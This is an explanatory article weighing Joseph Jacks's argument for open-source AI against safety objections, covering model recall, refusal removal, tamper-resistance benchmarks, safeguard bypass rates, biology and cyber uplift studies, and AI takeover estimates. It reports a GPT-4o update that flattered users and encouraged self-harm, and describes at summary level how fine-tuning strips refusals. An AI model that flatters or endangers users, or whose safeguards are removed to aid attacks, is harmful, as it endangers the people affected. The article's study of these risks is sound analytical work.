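# Joseph Jacks's case for open-source AI and the objections of AI safety commentators

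## What does Joseph Jacks argue, and who has answered him directly?

Joseph Jacks is a technology investor who founded OSS Capital, a venture capital firm that backs companies built on open-source software. He thinks all software should eventually be open source. He also opposes heavy regulation of artificial intelligence (AI) and has said such regulation would hold humanity back by centuries. His views are part of a wider dispute over whether the developers of powerful AI systems should publish them for anyone to download and change. Supporters want to keep the technology out of the sole control of a few companies. Critics object that a developer cannot take back a published system and that some people will use it for attacks. Many of these critics come from AI safety, the field that tries to prevent AI systems from causing serious harm.

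### Open and closed models

Open-source software is software whose developers publish the source code, the text that programmers write, under a licence that lets anyone use, study, change and share it. The idea goes back to the programmer Richard Stallman, who began promoting it in the early 1980s as "free software". In 1998 a group of developers renamed it "open source", partly because "free" suggested that it cost nothing.

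An AI model fits this scheme awkwardly because nobody writes its most important part. A language model is a very large mathematical function. During training, a computer runs text through the function, compares its prediction of the next word with the actual next word, and adjusts the function's internal numbers, called weights, to improve its predictions slightly. After an enormous number of these adjustments, the weights hold everything the model has learned. Anyone who has the weights and suitable hardware can run the model or fine-tune it, which means training it further so that it behaves differently.

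How open a model is depends on which of these things its developer hands over.

| Kind of release | What the developer publishes | What an outsider can do |
|---|---|---|
| Closed model | Access through the developer's own service | Send requests and read the answers, within the developer's rules |
| Open-weight model | The weights | Run the model privately, fine-tune it, share the result |
| Open-source AI, in the strict sense | The weights, the code and enough about the training data to study and rebuild the model, under a licence with the freedoms of open-source software | All of the above, and also examine how the model came about |

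Many people say "open-source AI" when they mean only that the weights are available. Meta used the term this way in July 2024 for its model Llama 3.1. It published the weights but not the training data, and its licence ruled out certain uses and required very large companies to ask permission. Changelog's *Open is the way* (2024), a podcast interview with Jacks from the same month, put quotation marks around "open source" when describing the release. The distinction matters for any argument that relies on an analogy with open-source software, because an open-weight model may lack some of the properties that made the software trustworthy. It matters less for arguments about misuse, because an attacker needs the weights and has little use for the training data.

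### From Kubernetes to OSS Capital

Before he became an investor, Jacks founded Kismatic, one of the first companies to build a business around Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines that Google released as open source in 2014. He also started KubeCon, the Kubernetes community's conference. The software company Apprenda bought Kismatic in 2016. His next start-up, the data company Aljabr, did not succeed, but around that time he began a series of blog posts about companies that make money from open-source projects, which led to a fund. According to TechCrunch's 2024 interview *Joseph Jacks bets on open source startups*, he set up OSS Capital in 2018 with no venture capital experience. By the time of the interview, he had raised three funds of about $50 million each and made roughly 80 investments, most of them in very young companies.

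Most of these companies follow a model called open core. The central program is open source, so customers can inspect it and run it on their own machines for free. The company earns money by hosting the program or selling additional proprietary features. In an earlier interview, Jacks said that some users of a successful project will never pay because the free version does all or nearly all of what they need. Other users, he said, work inside companies and want the program connected to their own systems, or want monitoring and security controls, and a business can charge for those. He expects open-core companies to replace their fully proprietary rivals.

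### His case for open source

In that earlier podcast interview, Console's *OSS & Investing* (June 2022), Jacks explained why he favours open source. The host, David Mytton, asked him about software in general, and they did not discuss AI models. ChatGPT was released five months later. The interview shows the principles Jacks held before the AI dispute became heated, but it shouldn't be read as a reply to objections that nobody had yet put to him.

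Jacks began by arguing that open source is the best way to build digital technology. He estimated that 80 to 90 per cent of the code behind a typical application is already open. He attributed open source's growth in recent decades to the billions of people who had come online and to GitHub, the site where developers publish code and propose changes to one another's projects. Because this argument is about results, it could be right for databases and web browsers but wrong for AI models, and accepting it does not commit anyone to openness as a matter of principle.

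Jacks told Mytton that it is "always better" to trust many people held to a high standard of transparency than a few held to a very low one. Apple's billboards equate the iPhone with privacy, which he called a "categorical lie" because users cannot check what a closed product does. He pointed to the messaging app Signal, whose code is public, as the sort of product people move to once they start caring about such things. He also admitted that he is a happy iPhone user, and accepted that people trade some trust for convenience.

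The trust argument is the part of the interview that applies most naturally to AI. People who depend on a closed model cannot see how its developer trained it or what instructions the developer added, and they have no say when the developer changes or withdraws it. Publishing the weights removes that dependence on the developer. It helps less with inspection, because people cannot read billions of numbers and understand them as they can well-written source code.

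Jacks also argues that open source is neutral, and this part of his case bears most directly on the safety debate. He said he hoped people would understand open source without attaching ethics or ideology to it. He observed that terrorists, and states that commit atrocities against their own populations, use the same projects that transform industries. "And that just is," he said. "You can't discriminate." He regards this as one of the fundamental tenets of open source, and the Open Source Definition, the standard by which the software world judges licences, does forbid discrimination against any person, group or field of activity. Its principal author, Bruce Perens, was Jacks's business partner at OSS Capital.

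### Is he an absolutist?

The remark about terrorists is absolutist on one point, since Jacks allows no exceptions to the rule that an open-source licence must treat all users alike. But that rule covers only the terms on which people publish. A laboratory that withheld a model's weights because it judged the model too dangerous would not violate it, and the rule does not settle whether a government may forbid a particular release. The conclusion that every AI model should be open needs a further premise, either that withholding a model always does more harm than releasing it or that no company or official deserves the power to decide. Jacks's views on trust are closer to the second premise, though in 2022 he was explaining why people would come to prefer open products, not proposing a rule for dangerous ones.

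Jacks takes a moderate position on software as a whole. When Mytton asked whether all software should be open source by default, he answered that it should "eventually" but that he did not think it "necessary today". He said the world works well partly because some software is closed, and that his own investments benefit from combining closed code with an open core. He wants the shared foundations to open first and the commercial layers later. He also said that a licence that departs too far from open-source tenets stops being open source, and that this "isn't necessarily bad at all".

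In that interview, Jacks made no exception for dangerous technology. He brought up the worst uses himself, but treated them as a fact about general-purpose tools and did not suggest that they were a reason to withhold one. His examples, however, were ordinary programs. An operating system on a terrorist's laptop contributes little to an attack. A model that could guide a novice through making a weapon would contribute much more, so the argument from neutrality is weaker there. The most important question his 2022 remarks leave open is whether he would keep such a model closed, or let a government do so.

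### What he has said about AI

Jacks's bluntest statement on AI policy is the title of a podcast episode, *AI over-regulation will hold us back by CENTURIES*. Tom Edwards interviewed him for the first season of his technology show, some time before May 2024. They discussed OpenAI and regulatory capture, "e/acc vs Doomerism", the possibility of humanity losing control of AI, the difference between open source and open weights, and the flaws of the transformer, the design behind most current language models. The episode's published notes attribute the title line to Jacks but list the rest only as topics, without reporting what he said about them.

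Jacks's forecast that over-regulation would lose us centuries is extraordinary if taken literally. A national law that slowed AI for ten years would set that country back about ten years, and less if it could import products from developers abroad who kept working. To lose centuries, either restrictions would have to bind nearly every country for generations, or the early years of AI progress would have to be so valuable that missing them put a civilisation permanently behind. Some enthusiasts believe the latter. Without a supporting argument, the figure is better read as a sign of how strongly Jacks feels about regulation than as an estimate of the delay it would cause. The word "over-regulation" also leaves him room to accept some rules, and the title does not specify how much regulation is too much.

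Regulatory capture, one of the topics Edwards raised with him, happens when companies shape the rules that govern them to their own advantage. OpenAI came under suspicion of this after its chief executive, Sam Altman, told a US Senate hearing in May 2023 that a government agency should license the most capable models. Opponents of licensing replied that small companies, unlike rich ones, cannot afford the lawyers and safety tests. Developers of open models also worry that any duty to prevent misuse by users would fall much harder on them, because they cannot see what people do with published weights, whereas a company running a closed service can watch for forbidden requests and block them. The charge of capture is serious, but a rule can suit the incumbents and still prevent a disaster, so whether it is worth having also depends on how likely the disaster is.

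The other topic, "e/acc vs Doomerism", uses nicknames for the two camps. Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is a movement that favours faster technological progress and opposes most regulation of AI. Its adherents call people who fear that AI could cause a catastrophe "doomers". An investor who warns that regulation could delay progress by centuries is closer to the first camp, but supporting open models is a separate position from accelerationism. Someone can support open models while thinking the danger of advanced AI is real, or want rapid progress from companies that keep their models closed.

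### Bittensor

Jacks has invested in an alternative to the large AI companies. In *Could Bittensor End Up Being the Only Crypto/AI Project That Matters?*, an episode of the cryptocurrency podcast Unchained, he and his OSS Capital partner Sami Kassab explained why their firm had gone "all-in" on Bittensor, an open-source network that pays people to supply AI services. The network consists of many smaller markets called subnets, each with its own task. Participants called miners compete at the task, for instance by running a model that answers questions. Others, called validators, score the miners' work, and the network pays out its own currency, TAO, according to the scores. Bitcoin works similarly, but it rewards computers for solving arbitrary puzzles.

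Bittensor appeals to believers in open source because no single company decides who may take part. The writer and investor James Altucher wrote *The Next OpenAI is Tokenized* after recording his second podcast with Jacks on the subject. In it, he compared Bittensor to the early internet, where anyone could build something without asking permission, and complained that a handful of corporations hoard and ration AI. These views are Altucher's own, and he was buying Bittensor's token, TAO, every month when he wrote the piece.

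A decentralised network is not automatically an open-weight one, since a subnet can pay a miner for good answers without requiring the miner to publish the model that produced them. Backers of the network like that no company can shut a user out, but this also makes it hard to see who could withdraw a model that turned out to be dangerous. Towards its end, the Unchained conversation covered the dangers AI poses to humanity and whether Bittensor could reduce them. Bittensor might reduce the danger of a few firms holding too much power, but it offers no obvious protection against a miner or a customer who means harm.

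### Who gains

Jacks has a financial interest in the outcome of this debate, and he has been unusually frank about his motives as an investor. He told TechCrunch that "OSS Capital does not invest in open source", which he described as a licensing model and a philosophy. He said his firm invests in commercial open source to multiply its clients' money, and that he was "very interested in making tons of money" himself. He also agreed with Chad Whitacre, the head of open source at the software company Sentry, that open source is not a business model. These views are consistent with his belief in openness, because he thinks capitalism spreads open source faster than charity could. But he stands to profit if start-ups can build on capable models without paying a closed laboratory, and more directly if Bittensor's currency rises. TechCrunch put the firm's stake in Bittensor and two other crypto-related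 ventures at $40 million in all.

Closed laboratories have the opposite interest, since customers who can download a comparable model need not pay to use theirs. The Cornell computer scientist Yoav Artzi (2026), in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, complained that self-interest on every side had taken over the discussion and kept it shallow. The interests do not divide neatly, however. Simon Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, described a July 2026 letter supporting open weights that 235 companies had signed. The signatories included Nvidia, which sells the chips that both open and closed models run on, and OpenAI, which signed later. Motives are a reason to check the claims of Jacks and of the laboratories with equal care, but they are weak evidence about whether those claims are true.

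### Direct replies to Jacks

It is hard to find a published exchange in which an AI safety researcher objects to Jacks by name and he replies. The closest examples are questions from podcast hosts. Mytton asked about open source by default, and Jacks gave a clear answer that included a concession, but the question was about software. Edwards raised the loss of human control, which is much closer to what safety researchers worry about.

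Part of the explanation may be that the organised opposition is smaller than advocates of openness tend to assume. In August 2026, the blogger Scott Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* that most AI safety organisations had stayed "quietly neutral" on the question, and that he knew of none that campaigned mainly against open weights. A few had proposed policies that would in practice rule out such models, but they treated this as collateral damage. Alexander counted himself neutral too. He doubted that open weights could last, and preferred to wait for that to become clear rather than put political effort into a ban.

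Most existing objections address open weights in general rather than Jacks specifically. Alexander argues that a developer can train a model to refuse to hack, but anyone who downloads the weights can retrain it to hack. Before a release, developers commonly ask testers to attack a model and look for harmful behaviour, which is known as red-teaming. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a weekly survey of AI news, argued in *AI 37 moving too fast* that testers of an open model must also attack every modified version that someone could make at modest expense, "since that is what you are releasing".

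## Can a released model be recalled or kept safe?

The modified versions that worry Mowshowitz can also spread without the developer's knowledge, because anyone can copy the weights file and pass it on. Many safety researchers conclude that a developer cannot reverse the decision to publish a capable model.

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) explains why a developer cannot recall a released model or control its use. Copies of a popular model spread quickly to private machines in many countries. The developer cannot monitor how they are used, so it cannot cut off a user who is planning a crime. If it later discovers a fault, it can publish a corrected version, but nobody has to install it, and someone who wants to exploit the fault will keep the old one. The fault therefore persists for as long as anyone has a copy of the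 old version.

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version. But if a similar fault had turned up in its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which had over 3 million downloads a month when Casper and colleagues wrote, OpenAI could only have offered a better version and asked people to switch. Websites can still delete a bad model, which makes it harder to find, and most ordinary users will move on to newer ones. However, the people who keep it are likely to include some who want it for its faults.

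A developer can withdraw a closed model only while its weights stay secret. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its first LLaMA model to approved researchers. About a week later someone posted them on a public forum, and Meta had no more control over those copies than if it had published the weights itself. A closed laboratory with poor security therefore offers less protection than it appears to, although a thief may prefer to keep a stolen model private.

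The power to withdraw a model can also hurt its users. In June 2026, the US government barred foreign nationals from using the newest models from Anthropic, which makes the closed Claude models, according to Ars Technica's *How Anthropic may have talked itself into an AI export ban* (2026). No government can cut off access this way to weights already on a customer's own machines. This independence from the developer suits Jacks's argument about trust, but it also rules out a recall. The following month, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models for the British government, published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* The paper described open models as a dependable base because providers cannot change or withdraw them, and warned that publication creates a persistent risk of misuse for the same reason.

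### How well safeguards survive

The developer of a closed model trains it to refuse harmful requests and usually also runs separate filters on requests and answers. A developer can publish such filters along with the weights, but anyone running the model at home can leave them off. The trained refusals are part of the weights, but people can remove those too.

People often modify released models so that they no longer refuse requests. In May 2026 Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models, listed over 6,000 models modified this way with one recent technique, up from about 600 in 2024. The figures come from an NPR story, Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*. In it, Noam Schwartz, who runs the AI security company Alice, said the work used to take a senior data scientist but anybody with a $400 laptop could now do it. The process can take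 a few minutes. The count excludes models that people modified by other means or never shared, and it doesn't measure how many people use the modified versions, or for what.

However, a cheap laptop can hold only a small model, and the strongest open models need far more memory. Cornelißen (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, wrote that the model of that name, from the Chinese company Z.ai, needs at least 217 gigabytes, and called the hardware hurdle brutal. This keeps out casual users more than organised criminals, who can rent the machines.

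In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) measured what happens when someone tries to remove a model's refusals. They tested 21 open-weight models against nine kinds of tampering, some hostile and some innocent, such as further training on harmless material. For each model and kind of tampering, they tried 40 settings and kept the most damaging one that lowered the model's score on a test of knowledge and reasoning by no more than a tenth. This limit excluded models that refused nothing but had become too incompetent to help a criminal. They scored each model's answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, based on whether it complied and how specific and convincing the answers were.

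Every model scored above 0.74 under its worst attack. Harmless training also raised the scores, so a business that adapts a model can weaken its safeguards by accident. Most of the models were small by current standards, with eight billion weights or fewer, but in shorter trials two models with 32 billion and 70 billion weights scored 0.86 and 0.93 under one of the attacks. A high score means that a model complies and answers in detail. How useful the answer would be to an attacker depends on how capable the model is, and these models were well behind the most capable ones. Sirisha Rambhatla, one of the researchers, said in the University of Waterloo's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models* that the weaknesses may not be unique to open models, and called open models essential to AI research and accountability.

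Some open models have safeguards so weak that an attacker hardly needs to remove them. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found that the published version of GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026, would help develop software attacks and blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than the American models it was compared with. AISI reported that safeguards barely hindered its own tests of recent open models. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), a study by Anthropic researchers, reports that simple techniques got past the next version's safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time but failed against safeguarded Claude models. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, but the two government bodies do not, and they found similar weakness in the earlier version.

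Users trick closed models into giving harmful answers too, but when their developers learn of a trick, they can block it for everyone and ban the accounts that used it, which makes the failure easier to contain.

Casper and colleagues report that altered open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic sexual abuse images of children. Models without refusals also have legitimate uses: security researchers study attacks with them, and police can use them to simulate terrorist plots. The developer of one popular tool for removing refusals told NPR that AI models are tools, much like search engines, and objected that a very small set of companies decides what is acceptable. Someone could agree with that objection and still want a limit on help with weapons.

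### Attempts to make safeguards last

Researchers have tried to train models to resist attempts to remove their safeguards. They often measure success by how many fine-tuning steps (rounds of adjustment to the weights) a safeguard withstands. The inventors of these defences commonly report resistance to thousands of steps or more, but Casper and colleagues found that even the best withstand only several hundred when other teams attack them. Even thousands of steps may take an attacker minutes and cost tens of dollars, though finding suitable training data could be another obstacle.

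Hossain and colleagues applied seven defences to three models each, and none withstood the full range of attacks while leaving the model useful. They also tested ready-made defended models. One of these lowered the worst-case harm score by 0.12, but scored about 0.18 on the knowledge test, compared with 0.45 for the ordinary version. Some defences did better against a weakened attack, and one cut a model's harm score from 0.56 to 0.07. Such defences might prevent accidental damage, or stop someone who gives up easily.

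Filtering the training data looks more promising. A developer removes text on a dangerous subject before training, so that the model has little knowledge for an attacker to unlock. Casper and colleagues describe filtered models that still lacked such knowledge after thousands of steps of hostile training. In one project, filtering used less than 1 per cent as much computing power as training, but it also removed many harmless documents. An attempt to filter data for gpt-oss was ineffective. A filtered model can also answer questions about the subject when a user supplies a textbook or paper, and models increasingly search for such material themselves. Filtering is harder to use in computer security because defenders need much of the same knowledge as attackers. The poor results in TamperBench concern refusals and are not evidence against filtering.

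Few developers report much work of this kind. Casper and colleagues read the documents for ten of the most-downloaded model families of 2025, each from a different organisation. Six mentioned choosing training data with safety in mind. Only OpenAI reported testing, before it released gpt-oss, what hostile fine-tuning could do to the model, and none mentioned training for tamper resistance. Developers may do more than they document. In July 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pointed to research on modular training as another possible route to safer open models.

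### What critics ask for

If nobody can rely on safeguards after a model is released, the best chance to prevent harm is before release. Few critics conclude that governments should ban open models, and Astral Codex Ten reported that most safety organisations have stayed neutral.

The AI researcher Richard Ngo proposed a conditional waiting period in 2024. He had a strong presumption in favour of open source, but wanted open models to stay a year or two behind the most advanced models so that the world could prepare for large risks. He thought they were already that far behind. If they looked likely to catch up, he would require developers to give people time to build a model into their defences before publishing its weights, much as security researchers warn a company about a flaw before announcing it. The waiting period would have a fixed length, because he feared that bureaucracy and special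 interests would otherwise prolong it.

Z.ai tried something similar in August 2026. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), the company said GLM-5.3 was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that it would hold back the weights for two weeks to strengthen its controls, while selected security partners had early access. A researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing safety consultancy, said in ChinaTechNews.com's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) that they knew of no Chinese laboratory that had previously justified such a delay publicly on safety grounds. The weights appeared on 28 August. Anthropic's researchers published their high bypass rates a month later, so the delay evidently did little to strengthen the safeguards. It may have helped the partners more, though two weeks is a short time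 to find and repair flaws.

In a July 2026 statement published by Anthropic, Amodei asked for mandatory testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, before release. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons and alignment, meaning whether a model behaves as its developers intend. He wrote that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and he called those without dangerous capabilities a public good. He also argued that forbidding American businesses to use Chinese models would not prevent attacks, because the attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

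Opponents suspect that such a rule would be a ban in practice. Astral Codex Ten noted that the industry expects open models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year, after which Amodei's praise for harmless open models might apply to none of the leading models. They have a sound argument for this suspicion. The developer of a dangerous closed model could pass the test by showing that its filters and monitoring work, but the developer of an equally capable open model would fail if testers assumed, with good evidence, that somebody would strip its safeguards. Even if the rule's wording were the same for both, Anthropic could then sell a model while a competitor could not openly release an equally capable one.

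David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, was among those who accused Anthropic of using safety to defend its business, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*. He also said that Amodei wanted a "DMV for AI", referring to the American offices that license drivers and register cars. Kahn (2026) replied in Fortune that many industries thrive despite safety regulation.

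How much the rule would forbid depends on the pass mark, which Amodei's statement does not give. If regulators failed only models that added a serious danger beyond what people can already get from models in circulation, most open releases would pass. If they failed any model that was good at finding security flaws, they would end open releases at the frontier, and defenders would lose a tool they want. Amodei argues for measuring the extra risk through testing rather than assuming it in advance. That is reasonable, but supporters of his plan should admit that it may prohibit some open models outright. He concedes that testing would have to be global, with China taking part. An American test alone would not stop people from downloading Z.ai's weights.

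Alexander prefers to wait because he expects governments to prepare badly but react quickly, so a first serious attack would bring restrictions without safety advocates having to fight for them. But those restrictions would stop only future releases, and the model the attacker used would remain in circulation. His approach works if small attacks come before catastrophic ones, which he thinks is likely because AI should make attackers slightly more effective before it makes them vastly more effective.

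### How much time the closed lead gives

Open models trail closed ones, which already gives defenders something like a waiting period. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures this lag from the day a publicly available closed model first matched each open model's score on a common index. On 3 December 2026, the best open model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. It had been 64 days behind when its weights were released a month earlier, and the gap grows daily until a better open model appears. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

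The lag is longer in cybersecurity. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry's October 2026 report for the research group Epoch AI, found that GLM-5.3 matched the scores of the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. In July, AISI estimated the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten for open models released between January and September 2025. The measured lag also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on tests whose questions are public and eight to ten on private ones. Developers can train on public questions, even by accident, so public scores may overstate open models' abilities. All these lags are shorter than the year or two that Ngo wanted, and his condition for a compulsory delay now looks close to being met.

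The time before an openly available model gains similar abilities matters only if defenders use it. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a closed model that could build sophisticated software attacks without human help, and at first gave it only to trusted defenders. Fasano and colleagues recount that these defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. By the end of August, GLM-5.3, which has strong abilities of the same kind, was available to everyone. In those few months, somebody also had to write the fixes, and users had to install them.

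Some security flaws take longer to repair. On 5 December 2026 Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The flaws lie in the underlying mathematics but do not affect the newer "post-quantum" standards, which cryptographers designed to resist quantum computers. The companies saw no immediate threat to the public. Both had planned to take several more years to move their own systems to the newer standards, but they brought the completion date forward to the first half of 2027, with critical systems earlier. In Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026), published three days before the announcement, eight technology companies had backed the US government's call for everyone to speed up the transition.

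Suppose a publicly available closed model had first been able to find these weaknesses on the day of the announcement. The two companies would then have nearly seven months, until the end of June 2027, to complete their move. If open models were three months behind, one could find the same weaknesses in early March, almost four months before that deadline. With the cybersecurity lag of six to seven months, an open model could find them in June or early July, about when the companies expect to finish.

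Raschka's count starts when a closed model becomes public, but the models that found the weaknesses were unreleased, so their real lead over open models is longer. He noted that laboratories may reach the same scores earlier in private. The full lead would include the time a laboratory holds a model before releasing it, which outsiders cannot calculate here because Anthropic and OpenAI are withholding their methods and the exact dates of their discoveries. A general index also does not measure skill at breaking codes, so an open model might reach the necessary skill earlier or later than its overall score suggests.

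Many organisations will also need more time to respond than two rich companies that knew about the problem first. If the weaknesses let an attacker read encrypted messages, someone could record traffic now and decipher it later, and changing the standard would not protect the traffic already recorded. The flaws may not stay secret for long either. The two companies pointed out that laboratories outside America also do research, and another laboratory could find the same flaws.

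Meanwhile, both companies are strengthening the safeguards on their commercial and internal models to stop them from helping with new attacks on widely used cryptography. A developer that had published a model with the same ability could add these safeguards only to its next release.

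## How much do open weights help biological and cyber attackers?

A developer's loss of control over a released model matters only if the model helps someone do harm that they could not have done without it. Researchers call this extra harm the marginal risk of the release. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) sets out a six-step method for judging it. The analyst specifies who might attack and how, describes the risk without open models, describes the existing defences, presents evidence of what open models add to the risk, assesses how hard it would be to defend against that addition, and states the assumptions behind the answer. The paper found the evidence lacking in many of the risk studies it examined, according to *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), the proceedings of a meeting on openness in AI.

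How much a release helps attackers depends heavily on what the analyst compares it with. A model that explains virology well adds something to a textbook and a search engine. It adds less if people can get a closed model to give the same explanation, and perhaps nothing if an equally good open model is already available. Supporters of a release tend to compare it with what people can already get, while critics tend to compare it with closed models whose safeguards work. The critics' comparison overstates the safety of closed models if people can bypass those safeguards. Supporters can miss a growing danger, because many releases may add up to a large risk even if each one adds little to the last.

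### Greenblatt's estimate

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, estimated the biological risk in *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* He wrote it in 2025, after Anthropic said it could not rule out that its new model, Claude Opus 4, would significantly help people with basic technical training make weapons of mass destruction. The company was most worried about biological weapons. Greenblatt estimated that releasing the weights of models with that ability would kill around 100,000 people a year in expectation. This is a probability-weighted average, with no deaths in most years and millions in a rare year.

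Greenblatt bases his estimate of 100,000 deaths a year on two main inputs. COVID-19 killed about 30 million people, and he thinks such models would raise the chance of a comparable pandemic by somewhat more than 0.1 per cent a year. Multiplying 30 million by 0.1 per cent gives only 30,000 deaths. Reaching 100,000 would require either an added chance of about 0.33 per cent or an average of 100 million deaths per pandemic. Greenblatt does not explain the difference, but he expects much of the harm to come from unusually deadly outcomes and from early attacks that inspire imitators, as mass shootings do.

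| Added chance of a pandemic per year | Average deaths if it happens | Expected deaths per year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 30 million | 3,000 |
| 0.1% | 30 million | 30,000 |
| 0.33% | 30 million | about 100,000 |
| 0.1% | 100 million | 100,000 |
| 1% | 30 million | 300,000 |

The added chance is the weakest input, because it depends on how many moderately competent people want to start a pandemic. One commenter objected that terrorists already have cheap ways to do enormous damage and rarely use them. Greenblatt agreed that a shortage of bioterrorists lowers the risk, but doubted that anyone could be confident there were too few to make even a handful of attempts. Another commenter thought Greenblatt's estimate of 0.1 per cent was too low. The estimate is a judgement, though Greenblatt says it is similar to those of relevant experts.

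His baseline is a world where nobody has released such a model and closed models have high-quality safeguards. If closed models give the same help to anyone who persists, open weights add fewer deaths than he estimates. He guesses that removing virology from a model's training data might cut the risk to a half or a third, leaving roughly 33,000 to 50,000 expected deaths a year. He thinks better screening by companies that make DNA to order could eliminate most of the risk at this level of capability, but not once AI can help invent new weapons. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) also emphasizes training and outside defences more when a developer releases the weights.

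### Why he would not campaign against release

Greenblatt values the lives lost at $100 billion to $1 trillion a year and doubts that the ordinary economic benefits of open weights are as large. On that comparison alone, he would count the releases as harmful. But he is more worried about AI systems escaping human control. He puts the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 30 per cent and expects AI, through takeover and other causes, to kill perhaps 20 per cent of humanity on average. Open weights show the public what AI can do and let researchers outside the laboratories retrain models and study their internal workings. He thinks these effects probably reduce the larger danger enough to justify the deaths.

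The required reduction is tiny on his figures. Twenty per cent of about eight billion people is 1.6 billion expected deaths, and 100,000 is one sixteen-thousandth of that. If open releases lowered the larger toll by even a hundredth of one per cent, they would more than offset a year of biological risk. But Greenblatt admits that they could instead raise the larger toll by helping outsiders build more powerful AI, which would add to the biological harm. His conclusion therefore depends on the direction of a small effect that nobody has measured.

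A commenter also questioned how much safety research gains from the largest open models. The commenter wrote that researchers had barely used the full versions of DeepSeek's models and mostly worked with much smaller ones, so releasing only small models would preserve most of the benefit to research. Greenblatt replied that some researchers did use larger models and that more would, but he thought there was a substantial chance that further open releases would hardly matter.

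He does not promote these releases, and says that doing so would mean accepting "a large tax in blood" for an uncertain benefit. But he advises people who mainly fear AI takeover not to spend their political effort opposing them. He would probably consider open weights harmful once models could speed up AI research by about half or keep themselves running and spread without human help. Jacks argues that open source is neutral, without weighing harms against benefits in this way.

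### Can AI help a novice in the laboratory?

Greenblatt's estimate applies only to models that give amateurs significant help, and early studies did little to establish whether any model could. In 2023 the pseudonymous blogger 1a3orn complained that the studies people cited against open models lacked a proper baseline. A chatbot's alarming answers are weak evidence of marginal risk unless a similar group tries to find the same information with a search engine. Some people in AI safety replied that they were worried about future models, not current ones. That reply did not address the complaint, since a study without a comparison group cannot support a forecast about later models either.

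Researchers have since run controlled trials. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest one in a physical laboratory. Over eight weeks, 153 people with very little laboratory experience attempted five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The organisers randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet plus leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent).

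People with AI got further through the intermediate steps. In an analysis they had not planned in advance, Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that AI made success at a typical one about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. AI may have helped moderately or not at all, but a tenfold improvement is very unlikely. The organisers had expected far more people to finish, 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it. At the completion rates they saw, the trial had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Participants also did not face some of the obstacles a real attacker would, such as obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory.

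In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (November 2026), Rodriguez, Mak and Admans traced part of the disappointing result to bad advice from the AI models. They reviewed the AI group's chats and notebooks for one task. The original analysis had counted 56 people as choosing the right materials, but only 29 had used both the right materials and the right method in their last attempt. Twelve succeeded, which is 21 per cent of the 56 but 41 per cent of the 29. Lack of practical skill may therefore have stopped fewer people than the trial suggested. Models from 2026 avoided several of the same mistakes. But the reanalysis did not test new novices in a laboratory, and those who received bad advice might have failed later anyway.

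Some biologists think people count too much on inexperience to stop attackers. *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, by Jia, Bostock and Mak, argues that the simplest route to misuse requires only basic laboratory skills. Their opinion is informed by about 60 years of combined laboratory experience, but 93 to 95 per cent of the trial's participants failed to complete the core tasks.

Novices gain much more from AI when they work only at a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices problems from eight sets of biology tasks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. The AI group beat experts on three of the four sets that allowed a comparison, but the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and no AI. The models alone often scored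 higher than the novices using them. The contrast with the laboratory trial suggests that good answers do not easily lead to successful experiments.

Both trials used closed models, so neither measured what open weights add. But the best open models now trail closed ones by only months, so someone who downloads one may get better help than the participants had in 2025. Zhang and colleagues found that 89.6 per cent of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the closed models' safeguards. If those safeguards were that weak in 2025, publishing an equally capable model would have added little risk. The marginal risk of open weights grows as closed models' safeguards improve.

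### Attack and defence in computer security

In computer security, attackers and defenders both need to find flaws in programs, whether to exploit or repair them. *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026) described Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.3 as a possible gift to companies that want a cheap way to check their own systems. Z.ai launched a service that uses the model to scan code for flaws. Fasano and colleagues criticised the release but accepted that the model could help defenders.

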